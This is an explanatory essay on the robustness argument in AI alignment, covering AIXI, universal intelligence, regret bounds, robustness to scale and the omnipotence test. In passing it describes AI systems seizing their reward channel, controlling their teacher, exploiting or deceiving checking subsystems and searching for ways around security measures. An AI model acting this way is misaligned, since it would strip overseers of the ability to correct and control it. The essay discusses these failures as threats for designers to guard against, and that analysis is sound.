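# The robustness argument for studying maximally general agents in AI alignment

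## Agents, environments and two ways to judge a design

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers disagree about whether their theory should describe ideal agents that could cope with any possible world or the systems people actually build. Those who want the general theory make the robustness argument, which is that a safety guarantee has to hold in situations the designers never foresaw, such as a hostile input or a simulated world, and that only a theory of very general agents can cover such situations. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that launched in 2026, takes a strong form of this argument and holds that researchers can pose the alignment problem only for highly general agents. A reader replied under the launch post that these ideal agents solve a different problem from the one advanced AI solves, because they treat reward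 as a quantity to maximise, whereas developers use it as a signal to bring about the behaviour they want.

Theorists are not alone in the worry behind the argument. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when the inputs shift or an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. People differ over the remedy. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) works almost entirely with mathematics because powerful agents do not exist yet and today's models do not display what he is trying to understand. One critic, in the longest reply to him, objects that humans and current models are both agents to some degree, and that there is no reason to trust a theory about later systems if it makes no predictions about either.

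### The basic terms

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. An agent is a system that observes and acts on an environment. In each turn, the agent picks an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going. In chess, for instance, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every turn before the end.

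The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to the agent's next action. Because a policy also covers histories that never occur, two agents can behave identically through a long series of tests and still have different policies.

An agent can earn high reward without being aligned. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that excels at maximising a reward defined on its observations may well do so by seizing control of the channel that delivers them. The definitions below measure how much reward a policy earns, so they are relevant to safety only to the extent that the reward reflects what people care about.

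### AIXI

The standard model of a maximally general agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is one answer to how an agent with unlimited computing power should act when it starts with no knowledge of its environment.

AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Before the first turn, AIXI gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the probability of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments start out far more probable than complicated ones. These starting weights are called the universal prior and date back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Random environments need no separate treatment because each one is a mixture of deterministic environments.

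After each turn, AIXI drops the programs whose output contradicts the history. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Suppose there were only three programs, of 10, 11 and 13 bits, and the latest observation rules out the 10-bit one. The other two have weights 2<sup>−11</sup> and 2<sup>−13</sup>, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If going left earns 1 under the 11-bit program and nothing under the 13-bit one, its expected reward is 0.8. If going right earns nothing under the 11-bit program and 3 under the 13-bit one, its expected reward is 0.6, so AIXI goes left.

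The real calculation looks ahead to the end of the agent's lifetime instead of a single turn. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action in turn *k*, for an agent that lives until turn *m*, in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

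The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* when a universal computer *U* runs them on the actions *a*. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning, in which AIXI picks the best of its own actions and averages over the environment's responses because it cannot choose them. The formula doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best. AIXI then takes that action, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

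AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. An action that reveals something useful leads to better decisions later, and AIXI already counts the reward from those decisions when it chooses what to do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, notes that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

AIXI is called "maximally general" because it requires so few assumptions about its environment. Theories of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, commonly assume that the rules of the environment stay fixed, or that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. AIXI requires only that the environment be computable, meaning that some program could simulate it. Most researchers believe that a computer could in principle simulate every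 physical process that uses finite resources. If so, the computable environments include every environment that could physically exist.

### Why nobody can run it, and why people study it

No computer can carry out the calculation, because there are infinitely many programs to check and some run forever without printing the next observation. No general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

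Limit-computability is a weaker requirement than computability. It requires only a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if no one can tell when it has settled. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in its usual form, with an infinite future, is not. One problem is that when two actions have exactly equal value, a program that keeps refining its estimates of both may switch between them forever. Another is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best and by defining value recursively, one turn at a time. The resulting agent is limit-computable, though still far too slow to be practical.

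Practical approximations of AIXI have had modest results. Hutter reports one that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Genewein and colleagues concede that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which does not provide plans for an engine.

The case for studying AIXI anyway rests partly on a historical analogy. Soares and Fallenstein recall that in 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through the full tree of possible moves. No machine can build that tree, but they argue that without the idea of it, it would be hard to say why anyone should trust a particular chess heuristic. The analogy depends on the assumption that general intelligence has an equally tidy ideal solution. Chess is a favorable example because it has fixed rules and a clear definition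 of winning.

A more direct reason to study AIXI is that it is precise enough to prove things about. Researchers can change one part of it and work out what follows. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces its reward with a wider range of goals. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) turns it into a pessimistic agent that leaves exploration to mentors, who are trusted demonstrators that can take over a decision. These results keep AIXI's idealisations, including the assumption that the agent stands outside the world it models. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such an agent "embedded" in *Embedded Agency*.

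### Average case, worst case and regret

Genewein and colleagues claim only that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any given environment, some other agent may do better. How much this matters depends on how one judges a policy, and a small example with made-up numbers shows how much the judgments can differ.

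Suppose an agent will face one of three environments, E1, E2 or E3, and its designers assign them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The designers can choose between two policies. Policy A scores 1 in E1 and E2 but causes a disaster in E3, where it scores −50. Policy B is cautious and scores 0.4 in all three environments.

| | E1 (weight 0.90) | E2 (weight 0.09) | E3 (weight 0.01) | Average case | Worst case | Largest regret |
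|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | −50 | 0.49 | −50 | 50.4 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An average-case guarantee applies to expected performance over a weighted set of situations. Policy A's average is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.49, and policy B's is 0.40. An agent that uses these three weights as its prior and decides as AIXI does picks A.

A worst-case guarantee holds in every situation in the set, however improbable, so the probability weights don't affect the comparison. B is better by this standard because its lowest reward is 0.4, while the other design's is −50. But B earns 0.6 less reward in E1 and E2, which together have 99 per cent of the probability.

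A policy's regret in an environment is the difference between the reward it earns there and the reward the best available policy would earn. If A and B are the only policies available, the best possible reward is 1 in E1, 1 in E2 and 0.4 in E3. Policy A has no regret in E1 or E2 and a regret of 50.4 in E3. Policy B has a regret of 0.6 in both E1 and E2 and none in E3.

In symbols, write *V*(π, ν) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, and *w*(ν) for that environment's weight. Then

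$$\text{average}(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V(\pi,\nu),\qquad \text{worst}(\pi)=\min_\nu V(\pi,\nu),\qquad \text{regret}(\pi,\nu)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\nu)-V(\pi,\nu).$$

Regret can still distinguish policies when a class includes an environment in which every policy does equally badly. Suppose we add a fourth environment in which every policy earns −100. The worst-case reward is then −100 for both A and B, so it no longer separates them. Their regret in the new environment is zero, because no policy could have done better, so their largest regrets remain 50.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Learning theorists therefore tend to look for regret bounds, which are worst-case guarantees that limit regret in every environment of a class. Averaging regret over the weights of the original three environments would favor A again, as average reward does. The average regret is 0.504 for A and 0.594 for B, and this gap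 of 0.09 is the same as the gap between their average rewards.

The example assumes that the agent cannot recognise E3 in time. If it could, a third policy could start like A, switch to caution, and do better than both. A policy already includes whatever the agent learns along the way, so learning does not help A when the first informative observation is the disaster. This is why traps are important. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had.

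The average-case result is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If the designers raise E3's probability from 1 to 1.2 per cent and take the difference from E1, A's average falls to about 0.39, below B's. Few people could defend a probability for an unforeseen disaster to that precision. AIXI's weights also depend on a choice, because they come from program lengths, which vary with the universal computer used. Switching computers changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour under some choices of universal prior.

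### Where the field comes from

Much of this work grew out of the technical agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote in 2014 and 2015. In it, Soares and Fallenstein called for agents that "behave as intended even in situations never envisioned by the programmers", and argued that even extensive testing could not justify enough confidence in a system without a formal understanding of why it should work. They treated AIXI as a partial statement of the problem and described what it leaves out. This line of research became known as "agent foundations".

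Vanessa Kosoy, whom Petillo introduces in an interview as an independent researcher supported by MIRI, set out her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018 and revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023). She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that could be used to prove a design is aligned, leaving doubt only about the model's assumptions. She too starts from AIXI, and she sees its lack of guarantees for particular environments as one of the main problems to solve, because an agent that does well on average over many possible universes still has to act in only one.

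## Four things "general" can mean

When researchers call an agent "general" or "robust", the claim may cover every environment, every way of building an agent, every input to one finished system, or every level of capability. The agents in the robustness argument are general over environments, meaning that a single agent should do well in whatever world it is in. But the worry behind the argument is often that someone may write a prompt that makes one particular model misbehave, or that a model may become more capable than its developers planned for. A guarantee of one kind of generality can provide no guarantee of the others.

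### Every environment

An agent is general over environments if it does well in every environment of some class without being told in advance which one it is in. A chess program and a separate driving program don't make such an agent unless something also picks the right program, in which case the agent is the two programs and the selector together.

One way to make "doing well" exact is a regret bound, which keeps the agent's regret below some small number ε throughout a class *M*:

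$$\text{regret}(\pi,\nu)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\nu\in M$$

In the standard formalisation of this sense, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead averaged an agent's performance across environments. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

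To turn the sentence into a number, they had to decide which environments to count. They wanted the class to be as large as possible, but if it included every possible pattern of responses, some environments would have no finite description and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. They therefore kept only the computable environments, as AIXI does. These include random environments if a program can compute their probabilities.

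Legg and Hutter also needed a score for each environment. Adding up reward over an unlimited future can give an infinite total, and the usual remedy is to discount later rewards. But an agent that discounts by 5 per cent a turn hardly plans more than 20 turns ahead, and any other rate would be just as arbitrary. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a rate by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's goal needs no separate description because the environment issues the reward, so giving the agent a different task means putting it in a different environment.

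Finally, infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and used weights like those of AIXI's universal prior. The result is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in E}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V(\pi,\nu)$$

where *E* is the class of environments, *V*(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν, and *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Researchers call this length the Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. The formula is the average-case guarantee from the previous section with one particular choice of weights. That choice is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of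 environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Suppose, for illustration, that a very simple environment rewards the agent each time it switches between two actions, and that its shortest description takes 20 bits, while that of chess takes 1,000. Under Υ's weights, an agent that learns to alternate can add about a millionth to its score, while a perfect chess record adds at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, therefore has a very low Υ. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten.

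Legg and Hutter then improve the crude learner step by step. Its table doesn't record its last action, so it can't learn to alternate, but a learner with a longer memory can. Neither learner plans ahead. In another of their environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. A learner that looks only one turn ahead will mostly rest, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb. In these cases the measure matches the ordinary idea that an agent with more memory and foresight is more intelligent. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. A complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

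An agent can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure and still meet with disaster, as their own example shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player answers "Yes" and keeps it if the player answers "No". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will have settled on "Yes". In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots a player who gives that answer. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent choice, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Their measure follows the same reasoning, since an agent that dies in this game loses at most the weight of this one environment, which may be tiny.

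Some results about AIXI come closer to a guarantee for each environment. Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments. The choice of universal prior affects these results too.

Υ is a definition rather than a practical test, because no program can compute *K*. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to build a test from a quantity that a computer can only approach in the limit. Any such test samples finitely many environments, so a good result is evidence, but not a guarantee, that the agent would do well in the others.

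### Every way of building an agent

A result is general over architectures if it holds for every system that meets a stated condition, whatever the system's design. *Universal Intelligence* defines an agent very broadly, as any rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given the history. An agent can be a program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by how well a system performs, though some AI researchers think that how it works inside should also count.

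One result about all these agents is a ceiling on their scores:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)\le\Upsilon(\text{AIXI})\quad\text{for every agent }\pi$$

Υ weights environments as AIXI's prior does, so saying that AIXI achieves the maximum Υ score restates the fact that it is optimal on average. This is unsurprising, because the measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

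The ceiling also covers agents that nobody could build. Several researchers have wanted the definition of intelligence to include limits on time and computing power, but Legg and Hutter consider that either superfluous or wrong. If physics already limits every machine, the definition doesn't need to say so, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful form of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. This is reasonable for a definition, but an engineer learns from the ceiling only that every real machine is below it.

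A theorem with a weaker condition covers more systems but lets us conclude less about them. A theorem about every possible agent, with no condition, can't conclude that they are all safe, because some possible agents set out to do harm. A safety theorem therefore needs a condition that rules out the dangerous agents, and someone then has to check that a particular machine meets it. Theorems about what any sufficiently robust agent must have learned have the same form, with robustness as the condition.

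### Every input

A system is general over inputs if, once its makers have finished it, it behaves acceptably on every input it could receive, including inputs that an adversary chooses. For an agent, the input is the whole history so far. Write *A*(*h*) for the set of acceptable actions after history *h*. The requirement is then

$$\pi(h)\in A(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

This requires somebody to specify *A*(*h*), although it looks simpler than a demand about environments. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) asked whether making language models larger would fix their failures on difficult inputs. They worked with classification, in which a model assigns a label to each input, because "correct behaviour" then clearly means giving the right label.

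Agents that act in the world have no such answer key. In the game with the $10 notes, the history before the thirteenth question is the same whether the questioner is about to pay or about to shoot. A rule based only on the history therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though "yes" is the best answer in one and fatal in the other. A designer could require caution after every such history, but an agent that refuses to act whenever acting would be punished in some possible world may end up doing nothing.

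Even when *A*(*h*) is clear, testing can't establish that a system stays within it. Demski and Garrabrant explain why with a deliberately simple problem in *Embedded Agency*. Someone wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If they can't understand the code, they have to run the program and watch. Some programs of length *L* eventually print a 0, and *BB*(*L*) is the longest that any of them takes to do so. An observer who has seen *BB*(*L*) ones from a program of that length can be certain that it is trustworthy, but after any shorter test it could still be the program that fails last.

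*BB* is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. A treacherous program can be short and still run for a very long time before it fails. For example, one line of code can print 1 for 10<sup>100</sup> turns and then print 0. The average is hardly better than the worst case. Even if every other program of length *L* failed immediately, the average would be at least *BB*(*L*) divided by the number of programs, which still outgrows every computable function. Trusting only fast programs doesn't help much either, because a slightly longer program can run far longer before it fails.

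These programs output symbols over time instead of answering questions, but the same argument applies, because each can be treated as a program that takes the number *n* as input and returns the *n*th symbol. The argument assumes that the tester can't see the code and that the code could be anything. Demski and Garrabrant say that the problem would be easy for someone who could examine the code. A guarantee over all inputs therefore has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

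### Every level of capability

A design is general over capability levels if it stays safe as the system becomes more or less powerful, or as some of its parts become more capable than others. Scott Garrabrant (2018) named this property in *Robustness to Scale* and divided it into robustness to scaling up, scaling down and relative scale.

A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to do something. To check this, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the system fully maximised whatever it is optimising. Suppose developers give an AI an objective and add restrictions so that the best way to achieve the objective also produces a side effect they want. A more capable version may find a way around the restrictions that doesn't produce the side effect. *Embedded Agency* connects such failures to Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to stop tracking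 a goal once something optimises the measure hard.

Robustness to scaling down addresses the opposite mistake of relying on the AI to be very good at something. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on those predictions. If its predictions were perfect, it would do only what they would approve of, but mistakes can multiply when the system builds many predictions of humans on top of one another. If each prediction were right 99 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, a chain of 100 would be entirely right only about 37 per cent of the time. No system works at every level of ability, however low, so Garrabrant asks only that a system fail gracefully.

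Robustness to relative scale means that a system's safety doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. In Garrabrant's example, one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems. If the proposer becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. *Embedded Agency* gives the case of generative adversarial networks, a machine learning method in which one network produces fake examples and another tries to spot them. Training can fail if one network becomes so good that the other has nothing left to learn from.

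Relative scale greatly increases the number of cases a designer has to consider. If there are two parts with ten possible levels each, a designer has ten cases to examine when assuming that the parts keep pace, and a hundred otherwise. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two kinds, because there is no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when developers train both in the same way. Another commenter thought that developers could often measure relative abilities, and might only need to assume that one training step does not improve a model much. The reply was that this fails when the two parts do different jobs, because a model can improve faster at one side of an unequal contest than at the other.

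A 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, *robustness to scaling down more important than i thought*, extends the idea from AI systems to plans for aligning them. Some researchers had argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because anyone who could fully understand a model's internals would catch every problem in advance. According to the post, this works only if interpretability is complete or nearly so, and merely good interpretability may miss what matters. A commenter objected that Garrabrant had written about a flawed AI, not a flawed method, and the post's author accepted the distinction. A plan can be sensitive to the quality of its methods even if the AI's capability never changes, so this extension requires a further kind of guarantee.

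Garrabrant allows that people may have to build systems without robustness to scale, provided they know they are doing so and are careful not to scale them up too far. He worries because he expects capabilities to rise quickly from an early stage, in which case the scaled-up versions will exist. Someone who expected slow and visible progress would have less reason to seek the same protection.

### The omnipotence test

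Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already proposed a stricter version of the check for scaling up. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks whether a program would do harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome. If it would, he wants designers to treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power. The policy applies to agents that will act in the real world, so a chess program is exempt.

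The AI can pass this test without having to use unlimited power well, because it can notice that something strange has happened and shut itself down. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a design in which programmers watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button, which works only if the AI gains power more slowly than people react. He would rather have the AI itself detect any new ability and wait until a programmer approves its use. He also prefers a narrow list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because new options then remain off limits until someone allows them.

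Yudkowsky's main reason is that designers can't be very confident about the limits of an advanced agent's power, so safety should not rest on their guesses about what it will fail to discover. He compares this to a flaw in rocket software that would make the engines explode whenever four planets aligned. NASA would not ignore the flaw just because no alignment was due for a century. It would conclude that the program handled some general case incorrectly. The comparison is persuasive about what a known failure reveals but less so about what to do next, because the rocket's code is probably easy to correct, whereas nobody knows how hard it would be to design an AI that passes the test. Yudkowsky does allow precautions based on realistic estimates of an AI's power, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

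A commenter on the Conjecture post noticed that the test scales up the AI but not human civilisation. If the AI gets its values from people, they are in effect one of its parts, so the test is also about relative scale.

In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an AI made of many subsystems had to remain safe even if one of them became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious one. He didn't expect huge gaps in power between subsystems to develop without being noticed by the AI systems that would be designing new AI systems. In his view, whether to design for such gaps therefore depended on how plausible they were. When designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe, he was unconvinced by the objection that a design that fails at some large gap might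 also fail at the real one.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI should remain safe in this case too. He argued that if it misbehaves when subsystem A becomes much smarter than subsystem B, the designers should have made it detect the gap and limit A or suspend itself. He asked Christiano what mechanism would otherwise keep the AI safe. A third participant replied that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely but had not claimed it would be safe.

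Yudkowsky thus asks for a worst-case guarantee over every combination of abilities, while Christiano would restrict the guarantee to gaps that might really occur. They are closer than this suggests, because Christiano is relying on someone to notice a large gap and Yudkowsky wants the AI to do so itself. Under Yudkowsky's remedy, though, a sufficiently powerful A might deceive the part of the system that detects the gap. Noticing that A has pulled ahead may be much easier than judging A's plans, but the detector itself still needs some robustness to relative scale.

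Direct evidence on how unevenly subsystems grow is scarce. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses 255 language models trained for the study to measure how the gap between a model's results in different test settings changes with computing power. It fits the ratio of the two error rates with a power law, in which the ratio varies as *C<sup>b</sup>*, where *C* is the amount of computing. If the worse setting's error rate is the numerator and *b* is positive, the gap widens. With a hypothetical *b* of 0.05, ten times as much computing would raise the ratio by about 12 per cent. Gaps that grew this smoothly would support Christiano, because developers could predict them. But the study compares a whole model's results across settings, whereas the dispute is about parts of one system. A fitted power law is also smooth by construction, so it can't rule out a sudden jump.

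### One kind of generality without another

A chess engine can be safe on every input even though it is useless for almost everything except chess. If the rules of chess changed, to use an example from *Universal Intelligence*, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it. Suppose an engine lists the legal moves in each position and can only choose from that list. There are far too many positions to test, but a programmer who has checked the code that makes the list can prove that the engine never moves illegally. The proof still holds if the engine becomes more capable, since a deeper search only picks better moves from the same list. It is unusual for a guarantee to cover every input and also survive changes in capability. Even if a developer could prove that one trained network behaves acceptably on every input, the proof would not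 cover a larger successor.

The upper bound on Υ applies to every agent, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will do after any particular history. If we replace an agent's response to one history with the worst one available, the result is still an agent, so the bound still applies.

AIXI is general over environments, but it is one fixed design. What researchers prove about AIXI need not hold for a trained network, even one that has matched it on every test so far. An approximation of AIXI also needs its own proof, because the proofs about AIXI assume the exact calculation. AIXI would probably also take the thirteenth note if a world that always pays has a shorter description than one that pays twelve times and then shoots.

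Extra assumptions can connect these kinds of guarantee. If a person who sends hostile inputs counts as part of the environment, an agent with low regret in every environment would do nearly as well against that person as any policy could. This requires that the class of environments include the adversary and that the guarantee hold for each environment in the class. If the guarantee holds only on average, an adversary with a small weight can do great damage while barely changing the average.

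| Sense | What "every" covers | Example result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Every world in a class, for one agent | AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, under some assumptions (*Embedded Agency*) | Whether the assumptions hold, and how an approximation would do |
| Architectures | Every system that meets a condition | No agent of any design has a higher Υ than AIXI (*Universal Intelligence*) | What a particular system does on a particular input |
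| Inputs | Every input to one fixed system | A chess engine that picks from a correct list of legal moves never makes an illegal one | How the system does at other tasks or after further training |
| Capability levels | Every strength of the system and of each of its parts | The same engine keeps to the rules at any depth of search | Whether an agent that acts in the real world can have this property |

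## The argument, premise by premise

The robustness argument is spread over several texts, and their authors rely on different parts of it. Put together, it has five premises:

- P1: A capable agent will meet or create situations that nobody foresaw.
- P2: One safety failure may be irreversible, while most capability failures are not.
- P3: Search finds rare failures, whether an adversary does the searching or the agent itself, so rarity does not protect anyone.
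- P4: Tests cover only foreseen situations, so assurance about the rest has to come from theory.
- P5: A theory broad enough to give that assurance must be a theory of maximally general agents.

The conclusion is that alignment researchers should study maximally general agents. P1 to P4 are reasons to want a guarantee that covers unforeseen situations. Only P5 is about which agents to study, so someone can accept the other four and still reject the conclusion.

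### The case for a broad guarantee

P1 is the worry behind Yudkowsky's omnipotence test on Arbital. *Context disaster* expresses a similar worry by comparing an AI's behaviour during development to draws from one barrel, and its behaviour once it is smarter or free to act in the world to draws from a similar barrel. Draws from the first barrel can tell us something about the second, but less than they tell us about the first. People who expect alignment to be difficult say that, on a scale from 1 to 10, our shock should be about 1 if good results in development did not carry over. Someone who answers 8 can agree that unforeseen situations will arise and still expect the system to handle them, so P1 also needs the claim that good behaviour may not carry over.

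Because of P2, developers can't wait for failures and then repair them, as they do with most software. AIXI Labs points out that textbook reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that an agent can always get back from one part of its environment to another. Such an environment has no traps, so a theory that assumes ergodicity can't describe irreversible mistakes.

P3 answers the objection that unforeseen failures would be too rare to matter. The person who writes the worst-case prompt in AISI's warning is looking for the failure, so it doesn't matter how rarely ordinary prompts trigger it. An agent that plans can also find rare failures through its own search. *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be* describes an agent with three neural networks, which propose actions, predict their results and rate the outcomes. The agent explores many possible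 futures and takes the action that leads to the highest rating. Suppose the rating network wildly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that considers ten random plans will almost never come across such a plan, but one that considers ten million almost certainly will, and will then choose it.

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same danger. He thinks that if an AI is searching for a way around its security measures, the design already has a bug, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing. On this view, designers should build a system that never runs such a search, so they don't have to predict everything the search might find.

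Kosoy gives the fullest defence of P4. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. A measured trend may hold only until the system enters a different regime, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently. Researchers who update their trend lines one step at a time may not foresee a sudden change three steps ahead. A proof is no protection if its assumptions are false, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she compares this to a provably secure protocol whose user picks a birthday as the password. Soares and Fallenstein add that an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites that a misaligned one does not, so theory could be necessary for safety even if engineers can build capable systems without it.

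P4 is too strong as worded. Developers can generate test cases at random, or ask people and other AI systems to look for failures, and both methods can turn up situations that nobody foresaw. A more accurate premise would be that tests cover only the situations that somebody or something produced in time. Kosoy's own claim is closer to this. She calls data insufficient by itself and thinks theory and experiment together can be extremely powerful.

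### From every situation to every agent

Suppose that P1 to P4 are all true. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the system that developers intend to deploy and *S* the set of situations it could meet. The developers then need to establish

$$\text{Safe}(\pi_0,s)\quad\text{for every }s\in S$$

In the formula, the word "every" applies only to situations. *S* can be as large as we like, but the formula covers only one agent. The chess engine that picks from a checked list of legal moves has a guarantee of this form, and its programmer needed no theory of intelligence to prove it.

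A theory of agents in general would cover a whole class Π of them:

$$\text{Safe}(\pi,s)\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }s\in S$$

This is harder to prove, and developers need it only if they can't say in advance which agent will matter. P1 to P4 give no reason to think that they can't. The argument is therefore invalid without P5, which needs its own support.

A second difficulty is that P1 to P4 require only that a system be *safe* across the widest class of environments, whereas a maximally general agent is one that acts *well* across them. A program that does nothing is safe in every environment but useless. Kosoy anticipates this objection in her interview with Petillo. She says an AI that does no harm is not enough, because someone else may build a dangerous superintelligence and people will need AI systems powerful enough to defend them. This adds a premise to the original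 five. It also supports less than maximal generality, because a defender has to understand and plan in our world, which is only one of the computable ones.

### The modest stance

The boldest statement of P5 comes from AIXI Labs' launch announcement, published in July 2026: "We can only pose the alignment problem in the setting of highly general agents." The lab sees the central question as how people can teach an agent to act competently and somewhat independently on their behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. For instance, an agent that learned to control its teacher might never receive another honest correction. An agent can't learn to avoid this mistake by making it, so it has to generalise from safer experience. The lab thinks the right language for this kind of generalisation is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length from which AIXI's prior comes.

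The lab would rather study efficient algorithms with proofs of correctness, if any existed for such rich classes of environments. It considers worst-case efficiency too restrictive a requirement, because AI has always relied on learned heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. The lab also thinks a safety theory that started from provably efficient algorithms would practically have to replace deep learning.

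Cole Wyeth, one of the lab's researchers, provisionally takes what the announcement calls the "modest stance", that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Someone can hold this view without believing that AIXI is the correct ideal of intelligence, and the lab treats that question as open. Wyeth is more ambitious in *AIXI Agent foundations*, a sequence of posts that proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for agent foundations. Researchers working in it would make informal complaints about AIXI precise, and he expects they would repair many of the faults.

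The word "smallest" is the problem with the modest stance. The lab has a good reason to reject models without traps, but a model with two possible environments and one irreversible choice already has a trap. Much of the computational difficulty also appears in small models. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that once a model allows traps, it is NP-hard even to approximate the best policy for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, which means no efficient general method is known or expected. Such small models do lack an open-ended supply of new situations to generalise to. That may be enough to make a rich class of environments necessary, but many classes lie between two environments and all computable ones, and the announcement contains no argument against them.

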